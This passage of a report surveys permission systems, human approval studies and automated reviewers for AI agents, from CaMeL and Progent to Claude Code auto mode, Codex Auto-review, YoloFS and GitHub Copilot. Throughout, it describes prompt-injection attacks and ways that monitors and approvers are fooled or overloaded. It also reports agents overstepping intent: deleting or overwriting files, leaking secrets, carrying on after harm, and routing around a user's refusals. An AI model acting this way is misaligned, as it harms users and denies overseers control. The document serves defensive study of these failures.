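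The same researchers showed why checking the order of tool calls is not enough by attacking CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added another ID to the message. The agent made the planned calls in the planned order but gave access to the attacker. A forged invoice with the wrong account number could work the same way.

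### Authority that becomes more expensive

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes giving an agent a budget for extra permissions. The agent has baseline permissions that don't use the budget, and it can obtain more within a limit that its owner sets. Each extra permission uses up some of the budget for every minute the agent holds it, and the budget refills over time. The organisation's security team also sets a ceiling, which bans some actions and combinations however much budget the agent has left.

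The cost per minute is *s* × Σ*hw*, summed over all the extra permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and *h* rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent's session already contains.

In the paper's example, the agent is not allowed to have untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending information out all at once. The value of *s* is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower *s*, because the agent may remember what it read.

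A worked example gives a coding agent 600 units, with five more each minute. To fix a fault, the agent reads the code for six minutes, then also gets permission to write for another six. This uses 93 units, whereas requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a simulated attack, an injected instruction makes the agent request private code from one repository after another. The agent obtains code from eight before the number of units required becomes too high, and the ceiling stops it from publishing that code. The owner receives one request covering the next 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

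These numbers only illustrate the proposal, which has no experimental results. An agent has no natural reason to save its budget, so it might ignore the prices. It might also save so much that it leaves the task unfinished. The limits also depend on the system having a complete list of the credentials and connections the agent can use, which the paper describes as its most demanding assumption.

Rising prices suit powers that become more dangerous the longer an agent holds them. They are much less useful for payments, because an agent that holds the power for only a second can send $48,000. For powers whose misuse nobody can undo, the proposal therefore applies the ceiling or requires approval for each use.

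### When nobody knows what the task will need

All these designs are hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the permissions it needs depend on tasks nobody has given it yet. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. Only the first task requires permission to write a comment. The system could erase the agent's working memory before writing a policy for the second task, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the memory, hostile text from the first task may influence the new policy.

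Progent lets a model and an approver decide how wide to set the limits. Risk-aware causal gating needs a defined goal and a description of every tool, which is practical for paying an invoice but harder for a request such as "find out why this supplier is upset". SEAgent doesn't have to predict the task, but its general policies can block legitimate combinations.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. MiniScope, another system for limiting agents, orders permissions by which OAuth scopes contain others, then uses an optimisation program to choose a low-penalty set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique. For example, the purchasing agent might be able to fetch an invoice using permission to read either all invoices or everything in one supplier's folder. Neither permission contains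 the other, so somebody has to decide which is riskier. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on excess privilege by discarding scenarios where the difference between tools was ambiguous, which a company cannot do as easily.

Tool descriptions can be wrong too. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reconstructs what each tool does from its code and records of its use, then limits the available tools and checks the calls at each step. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks in tests on AgentDojo, with task performance still high. The method could reveal that a supplier tool described as read-only can also change bank details.

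A ban on approving payments doesn't depend on predicting the task, so the company can make it permanent and let the agent's reading permissions vary.

### False denials, delays and work for people

The three tested systems differ in what they demand of users and developers.

| System | Effect on legitimate work | Extra computation or delay | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Little change in tasks completed | Model calls to write and update policies | Approving 6% of policy updates, unless approval is automatic |
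| Risk-aware causal gating | No failures at λ = 2, but half the tasks needing authorisation failed at λ = 0.5 | About 17% more text for the model to process than with the filter that ignored risk | Describing and labelling every tool |
| SEAgent | 5.13% of tasks with three or more tools wrongly flagged | Two-tool tasks took 5.62 seconds instead of 1.83 with its memory feature on | Checking labels and writing policies |

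The tasks differed too much to rank the systems by these figures. For comparison, Jing's policy gate and sandbox wrongly refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks.

Counting false denials can also understate the harm to useful work. SEAgent wrongly flagged none of the two-tool tasks, yet the share of correct calls fell by about eight percentage points. In a separate test with its memory feature, which selects what the agent remembers from earlier exchanges, the share fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second in another test, so most of the delay came from elsewhere.

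The time people spend on these systems is harder to judge. Checking the labels on 100 tools could take days, and somebody has to repeat the work when a tool changes. With Progent, a model does much of this work, but the user may then have to judge a proposed rule in the middle of a task. A finance manager might know at once whether to pay a supplier but struggle to decide whether a rule about permitted recipients is too broad.

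### Why these tests say little about approval

Most of these tests give the agent a harmless request from the user and a harmful one from an attacker. The agent does well if it completes the first and ignores the second. In a banking task, it can get full credit for sending money as the user asked, even if nobody confirmed the payment. This is a sensible way to measure resistance to prompt injection, but it doesn't show whether the agent would leave a decision to a person when required to.

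Where the systems include approval, the tests cover it only in part. Progent asks someone to approve a wider policy, not each action under it, so one approval can cover many payments, as with an open mandate. SEAgent can ask the user about a suspicious action, but all the policies in its tests denied such actions without asking. RiskGate's payment confirmation is a simulated tool, so no person considers an invoice.

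*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* (2026) comes closer to addressing irreversible actions. Its benchmark scores the damage from unauthorised actions partly by how hard it is to recover, so deleting the only copy of a file can count for more than changing a draft. But it too tests attacks, such as injected instructions and malicious tool descriptions, and an agent can overstep its authority without being attacked.

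A better test of approval would include actions that are correct but that only a person may authorise. Suppose the $48,000 invoice is genuine and every detail matches, but the manager has not replied. If the agent pays it, the test should record a failure. In other runs, the manager could refuse, approve an earlier version or withdraw approval before the agent sends the payment. Santos-Grueiro's experiments with withdrawn approvals cover part of this, but the main benchmarks for permission systems do not.

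## Studies of people who approve what agents propose

The tests of permission systems did not involve real approvers, but a company that reserves payment approvals for its finance manager depends on a person who may be busy or bored. The few experiments on people supervising agents are recent, and they give little reason to assume that the manager will notice a bad request.

### Permission rules that users wrote themselves

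In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people control an agent better when they set rules beforehand. Yan preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses and recruited participants in early August. The final sample was 113 US residents who did not work in software. All supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

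Each participant worked under one of three conditions:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or refused every action.
- With automated review, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
- With a user-written policy, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The system then applied their rules.

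| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions approved, when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The policies protected people least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions was high in all three groups (94.1% with per-action approval and 96.9% with automated review), so protection did not hinder useful work.

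Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the system later asked them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under policies, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules worked much like withholding a permission. They blocked 31 overreaching actions without needing anyone's attention, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

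One of the seven actions, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, was irreversible. When asked about it, 35% of participants with per-action approval agreed, as did 36% with automated review and 59% with policies. The automated-review results suggest that better detection may not be enough, because the model identified every overreaching action and people still approved almost half of them.

### Why the approval rates do not prove carelessness

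The 66.8% rate covers a different set of decisions from the 40.3% and 46.1% rates, so the difference doesn't show that writing a policy makes people approve carelessly. Participants in the first two groups had to decide on all seven overreaching actions, while those with policies decided only on the actions they had set to "ask". Someone who would have refused to let the agent read private messages could choose "never", and that refusal would not be counted. The rates also come from an exploratory analysis that Yan had not preregistered.

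Counting the 31 automatic blocks as refusals and the 15 automatic executions as approvals lowers the policy group's approval rate from 66.8% to 60.4%. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, so selection of this kind probably explains only part of the difference. The rest could come from the rules, the timing of the requests or differences between the participants. The groups may differ because Yan assigned people to conditions at random at first but later recruited extra participants for the policy group alone. The weaker blocking also appeared among the 94 participants from the initial random assignment, though only 16 of them had policies.

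Approving an action outside the task isn't necessarily careless either. All 31 people with policies who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, as did 88% of those with per-action approval. Many may have thought it was a good idea, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. There is some evidence of inconsistency, however. People with policies approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had said, before the task, that the agent should never take.

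The study was also a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those whose permissions blocked the least. Asking managers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way for a company to judge its approval process.

### Showing the consequence of an action

Sometimes a careful person approves a bad request because the request looks fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Even a trusted display of the exact request would not reveal the problem, which lies in how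 the agent made the file.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
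| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log in order of time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's limits, then gave the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, with links to the evidence. In the auditor example, the volunteer read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

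Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence is a little stronger that it made decisions faster than with the log, by about five seconds. With the information organised this way, a manager who approves 60 payments a day would spend about 33 minutes on them, compared with 16 minutes using the short descriptions.

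The consequence screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with the screen and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress too much when a file passes through several intermediate versions, and that a diagram or step-by-step derivation might work better.

The volunteers also had two advantages over a finance manager. Half the requests were harmful, which gave them good reason to look closely, whereas a manager might see one bad payment in a thousand. Every statement on the screen was also correct, whereas in a real system a monitor has to work out the consequences first. The researchers' own monitor found 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer who had come to rely on it might not notice the other 13. When the researchers let the monitor block actions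 itself, with no person involved, harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Software should therefore enforce the limits it can check, which leaves people with fewer and harder requests.

### Why people click "allow"

Software developers have more experience approving agents' actions than almost anyone else. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The results, from October, are self-reported and may make participants' behaviour look better than it is.

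Fewer than half of the respondents (47.7%) said that they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. The interviews suggest several reasons:

- Repeated requests become familiar. One developer began by worrying about permissions, then stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.
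- Requests interrupt the work that the agent was supposed to speed up. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".
- Deadlines leave no time for review. With three hours to deliver, another developer would read nothing, test the result and ship it.
- People feel protected by something else, such as a sandbox or an employer's safeguards.

Only some of this is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have had to approve so many requests. A developer in a well-built sandbox may be right to approve quickly because the sandbox limits the damage, but a finance manager has no such protection once a payment has left the bank. Training people on why they should read requests would do little for those who approve quickly to meet a deadline.

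Respondents paid more attention when the stakes were higher. About three-quarters (76.6%) checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. They also cared whether they could undo the action, and one developer relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request show whether the action can be rolled back and how, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't.

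They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If a manager clicked through 500 payments in a rush, an approval system that learned from those clicks might treat them as a wish to have such payments approved automatically. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. A manager who rejects a payment should be able to say whether the agent may correct the draft or must drop the payment.

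### A model in which more requests reduce safety

Asking people about more actions could let more harm through if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model. Turan assumed how quickly a reviewer tires rather than measuring it in an experiment on people.

In the model, the reviewer has a capacity *C* and catches every dangerous action in the first *C* requests. At a later request *ℓ*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is 1 − 0.02(*ℓ* − *C*), with a floor of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, that chance is 90% at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

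Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. A filter sends the actions that look riskiest to the reviewer, in random order, and lets the rest run. The number of dangerous actions that get through depends on how many actions the filter sends. The filter's accuracy in this example is invented.

| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions that run without review | Dangerous actions the reviewer misses, on average | Total that get through |
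|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending a reviewer all 100 actions lets through about twice as many dangerous ones as sending 30. But the result depends on the filter. If the 30 requests included only five of the ten dangerous actions, reviewing everything would be slightly safer. It would be much safer with a reviewer who could handle 100 requests without tiring.

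Turan's simulation used 125 coding actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. An attacker could exploit this weakness by burying one malicious request among many harmless ones.

The model's filter can only ask a person or let an irreversible action run, but a payment system can also hold a payment until the next day or pass it to a second manager. A company can therefore reduce the number of requests without letting the agent release payments by itself. It could stop requiring approval for harmless actions, combine small payments to the same supplier into one request, and divide the large ones among several approvers.

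### Anthropic's figures on automatic approval

The main alternative to human approval is to let another AI decide. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in this mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of permission requests under the older manual system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97%. Neither number shows how many mistakes people made, since most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the higher rejection rate suggests that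 people engage more with a whole plan than with a single command.

The engineering post gives separate error rates for three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | What the rate measures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% |
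| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to approval but the least precise. It represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not authorise overwriting the shared history. A payments classifier could similarly take a manager's message, "please sort out the supplier's invoice", as approval to pay $48,000.

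Anthropic later compared auto mode directly with people. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, some of that drop may reflect differences between testers who had clicked through many requests and those who had not.

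The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own code, and Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss. It also suggests that Turan's model greatly overestimates how many dangerous actions reviewers catch before they tire. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards, about nine of the ten dangerous actions in the example get through whether the filter sends 10, 30 or 100 requests. A company should check whether its approvers catch dangerous actions when they are fresh before it worries about fatigue.

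### Whether the figures cover irreversible actions

Anthropic gives no separate error rate for irreversible and destructive actions, although auto mode is meant to block them, among others, and the 52 real actions came from sessions where they can occur. Its August analysis comes closer by grading sessions from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). At level 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. A safety system had already flagged these sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

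Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injections aimed at outcomes such as financial fraud and stolen data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

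OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, is called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent approves or refuses its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, based on internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

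The published approval rate for such requests is 99.1%. It measures how seldom Auto-review blocks requests that users had approved, and those users may have been clicking "allow" out of habit. OpenAI tested safety with synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of those in which an agent exceeded its instructions, a category that includes irreversible operations, data transfers and weakened security. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers added other categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. Again, there is no separate figure for irreversible actions.

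An irreversible action may not reach the reviewer. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. If the sandbox lets Codex write to a folder, Codex can delete the only copy of a file there without review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer may approve even a high-risk action if it judges the user's authorisation sufficient. Most of the examined misses in auto mode came from the same kind of judgement about consent.

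### Whether an AI should approve in place of a person

AI reviewers have some advantages over human ones. Auto mode's success rate did not change with session length. Review by software also takes far less of people's time, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. An AI reviewer can apply the same written policy at any hour and under deadline pressure. It may still give different answers to the same question, as the models in Jing's tests did, but a company can measure and correct this inconsistency more easily than that of a tired manager.

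A separate reviewer also has a different job from the main agent, whose training rewards finishing the task and so creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

The objection with the most evidence is that reviewers can make the same errors. This can happen even when they run on different models, if they all look at the same information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that follows instructions stored in the project, so it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which it will delete. In tasks that hid harmful behaviour inside a tool, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of cases under six existing approval systems, including auto mode.

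The researchers' own system runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, shows the reviewer what happened, and undoes the result if the reviewer refuses. This reduced harm to 7.8% while blocking only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks that used a harmless tool. It works because the system can restore the project. Nothing sent from the computer can be recalled, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access during the trial run. A bank transfer can't be tried out this way, so a reviewer has to judge it beforehand.

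People and AI reviewers can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's comparison, auto mode missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Having a tester read the same requests as auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943.

The other objection is that nobody is accountable for the decision. A finance manager who approves a fraudulent payment can be asked to explain why, and may lose the right to approve payments. The company can name someone to maintain an AI reviewer's rules, but that person has never seen the $48,000 invoice. The objection is weaker when the manager hasn't read the invoice either, because recording who approved the payment doesn't recover the money. It still matters where the law or a contract requires a particular person's decision, and an accountable manager has at least some reason to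 read the invoice.

An AI reviewer can only estimate whether the manager would agree to a payment. For routine, reversible actions, a good estimate is often enough, and the tester study suggests it may be safer than a stream of approval requests. For payments it cannot recover, the company can let the reviewer refuse or hold them but not approve them. If the reviewer wrongly concludes that the manager has consented, the payment still waits for the manager.

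The reviewer should not be able to rewrite the draft either. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found that AI reviewers with the right to overrule an agent could turn correct decisions into wrong ones. An explicit list of possible actions prevented this in only one of two models, and that model also declined useful corrections.

The manager's approval is most useful when it is based on information the AI reviewer has not seen. The manager might know that the company cancelled the order last week, or could ask the warehouse whether the machine works. Such checks take longer than reading the AI's summary, but they can catch a mistake that both the agent and the reviewer missed.

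## Usage records, product rules and incidents

An approval step can protect a company only while it is switched on. Most evidence about how people use approvals outside experiments comes from coding agents, which are far more common than agents for other work.

### How often people let an agent run without asking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, in Claude Code and through the interface developers use to build their own agents. It found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer stretches. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience.

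The Decoder also reports that experienced users did not intervene much more often than new users, so a switch from approving actions to watching the agent and stopping it when necessary could explain at most part of the change. Experienced users may also have had better backups or chosen safer tasks. The 20% is a share of sessions, not of risky actions, so it doesn't show how many deletions ran without review.

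The figure also dates from February. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so many users who never open the settings now leave most approvals to an automated check.

### 290 reports of misused file access

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked the agent's labels.

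Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as login keys in 17%. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent and 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

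| Source of the failure | Reports | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | It chose an action that did not match the user's intent (130) |
| The software that runs the model's tool calls | 218 | Its safeguards failed (147) |
| The user's review | 105 | The user had approved everything in advance (80) |

Many reports had several causes, so the three totals add up to far more than 290. The model's failures include 56 reports in which it did not follow an instruction. In 28 of these, the software had deleted the instruction from the model's working text when shortening a long session. If a manager told a purchasing agent in the morning to seek approval, the agent might have no record of the instruction by the afternoon.

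Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative requests, including six that involved both. In the 80, the user had turned on a setting, often called "YOLO mode", that lets every action run without an approval request. No person considered the harmful action, so these reports are evidence about the danger of switching approval off, but they don't show how well people judge the requests they read.

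In the 31 cases, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed a long script and offered to stop asking about that editing command, so the user could easily have given standing permission when they wanted only one small edit. In most of the 17 security advisories on approval failures, the product did something that the approval did not cover, whereas here it could run exactly the command the user approved and still cause unexpected damage.

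Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because users who receive a stream of requests they cannot interpret end up approving everything. This is plausible and fits what developers said in interviews about why they click "allow". But the reports are often brief complaints, so it is hard to establish why someone turned approvals off.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

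People don't file fault reports when an agent works properly, and the number of sessions without faults is unknown. A later study by Anthropic gives some idea of the scale. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users run Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but the study included an average of fewer than two sessions per person, so it must have sampled a small part of the total.

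Of the 290 reports, 97 concern Claude Code. Suppose that its users ran 10 million sessions over the period and that every report described an incident. The reported rate would be about one incident in 103,000 sessions. If only one incident in 100 led to a public report, the true rate would be about one in 1,000. The session count and the reporting rate are both invented, and changing either could make the agent look very safe or quite dangerous.

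Reports can also miss serious harm. Of those that recorded whether the affected user noticed, 8% describe users who did not, typically because the agent had silently sent out login details. Security researchers found these cases, and there are probably others that nobody has found. The report counts also can't be used to rank the products. Claude Code has more reports than Codex (97 against 61), but it may also have had more users, or more users who post on GitHub.

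The reports are much better evidence of how failures happen. One well-described case is enough to prove that an agent banned from using its deletion tool can still run a deletion command, and a company can check its own system for the same gap.

### Holding file changes until a person commits them

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to stop asking people to predict what a command will do, and let them look at what it did. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's real files:

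1. The agent runs its commands on a view of the files. YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the originals alone.
2. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier state and try again.
3. YoloFS cannot reverse the reading of a secret, so it controls reading in advance. When a command tries to open a file that the user has marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and names the file. If the user doesn't answer in time, the command gets no access.
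4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

The agent cannot commit its own changes, edit the access rules or answer the requests. This separates preparing a change to files from approving it, as a payment system already does for payments. On an ordinary computer, by contrast, a deletion takes effect as soon as the command runs, so there is no later approval step to withhold from the agent.

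The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-formatting script that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the original files were still intact because nobody had committed the changes.

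In those three tasks, preventing the loss depends on a user reviewing the changes, and the experiment included no users. In one task, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent reported the deletion but treated it as an ordinary part of releasing software. A user who read the same list of changes might agree, particularly if the deletion were one line among hundreds. The lists in the experiment were short because the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. The result shows that YoloFS gives users a chance to prevent the loss, but the experiment did not measure how often they would do so.

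A second test used 112 simple file operations. Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and its average number of requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS. Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. These averages count only requests that held up the agent, so they exclude the final review that YoloFS requires before any change becomes permanent. YoloFS may still be preferable, since reviewing known effects once is probably easier than guessing several times what commands will do.

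The method protects only files. It would not hold back an email or a bank transfer, and an agent that is allowed to read a password inside its project folder could still send it elsewhere. For a payment, the nearest equivalent is a saved draft that the agent can edit and that goes to the bank only after someone approves it.

### Whether a coding agent may approve its own work on GitHub

GitHub already separates proposing a change from making it binding. A developer or an agent proposes the change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can open pull requests but by default has little power over what happens to them.

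| Step | Who takes it by default | What a setting can change |
|---|---|---|
| Run automated scripts on the new code | GitHub, after a person with write access agrees | An administrator can remove the need for agreement |
| Give a required approval | Someone other than the person who asked the agent for the change | An administrator can let Copilot's code review give approvals that count |
| Merge the change | A person | A user can turn on Agent Merge, which merges when GitHub's conditions are met |

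GitHub states in its security documentation that its cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own pull requests as ready for review. The person who requested the work cannot approve it either. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository (a project's store of code) requires approvals, another reviewer must provide them. GitHub in effect treats the agent's work as the requester's own. The rule against requesters approving the work helps only where the repository's owners require approvals.

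Since September, the second approver does not have to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's reviewing tool give approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub cancels the approval if anyone adds new code afterwards. This cancellation rule, which also applies to human approvals, is a simple form of effect binding.

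The reviewing tool is separate from the cloud agent that writes code, but both may now work on the same pull request. In August GitHub (2026) extended full Copilot reviews to the cloud agent's work. Neither the September announcement nor GitHub's guide to code review excludes that work from Copilot's approvals. An administrator who turns approvals on should therefore test whether one Copilot tool can approve what another has written, because the log would then show an author and an approver but no second person.

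The writer of a change can also influence the reviewer. According to GitHub, Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the version of the code under review, so developers can try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. An agent that had read a malicious note might add a line telling reviewers to ignore changes to the payment code. Parisel's method checks for this kind of decision manipulation, in which an agent influences whoever controls its access. An administrator can reduce the danger by leaving the instruction files off the list of files Copilot may approve.

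GitHub says that once a user turns on Agent Merge in the Copilot app, the agent fixes whatever is blocking the pull request and merges it as soon as GitHub allows. If the repository requires human approval, Agent Merge only carries out a person's decision. But the only human decision may be to turn on Agent Merge if Copilot's approval is enough, and the user may do that before the agent has written its final changes.

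An agent may be able to do damage even if its code is never merged. The automated scripts that test new code can have access to passwords and other secrets, and GitHub warns that running these scripts without approval may let unreviewed code from Copilot read those secrets or gain write access to the repository. In access-control theory, the agent would have no permission to change the shared code but might gain the authority to do so through a script.

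### What a Dot may buy or send without confirmation

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents that work in the background and can use a person's email, calendar and other apps. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, each Dot starts with built-in rules about when to ask for approval, and users can add their own. When a Dot researches something without being asked, its tools are read-only, so it cannot send messages or operate the user's browser.

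Outside that mode, whether sending an email needs approval depends on a setting. Engadget reports that Dots use ChatGPT's existing app controls, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes. Under "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", ChatGPT asks before it changes or sends anything. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it approves minor actions itself, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase as examples of actions that may need more review.

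The broadest setting, "Allow all actions", removes the additional confirmation requests for every action the app supports. OpenAI doesn't offer it in the standard account-wide menu, but it may be available for a single app. If a user chooses it for a mailbox, their Dot could send emails without confirmation.

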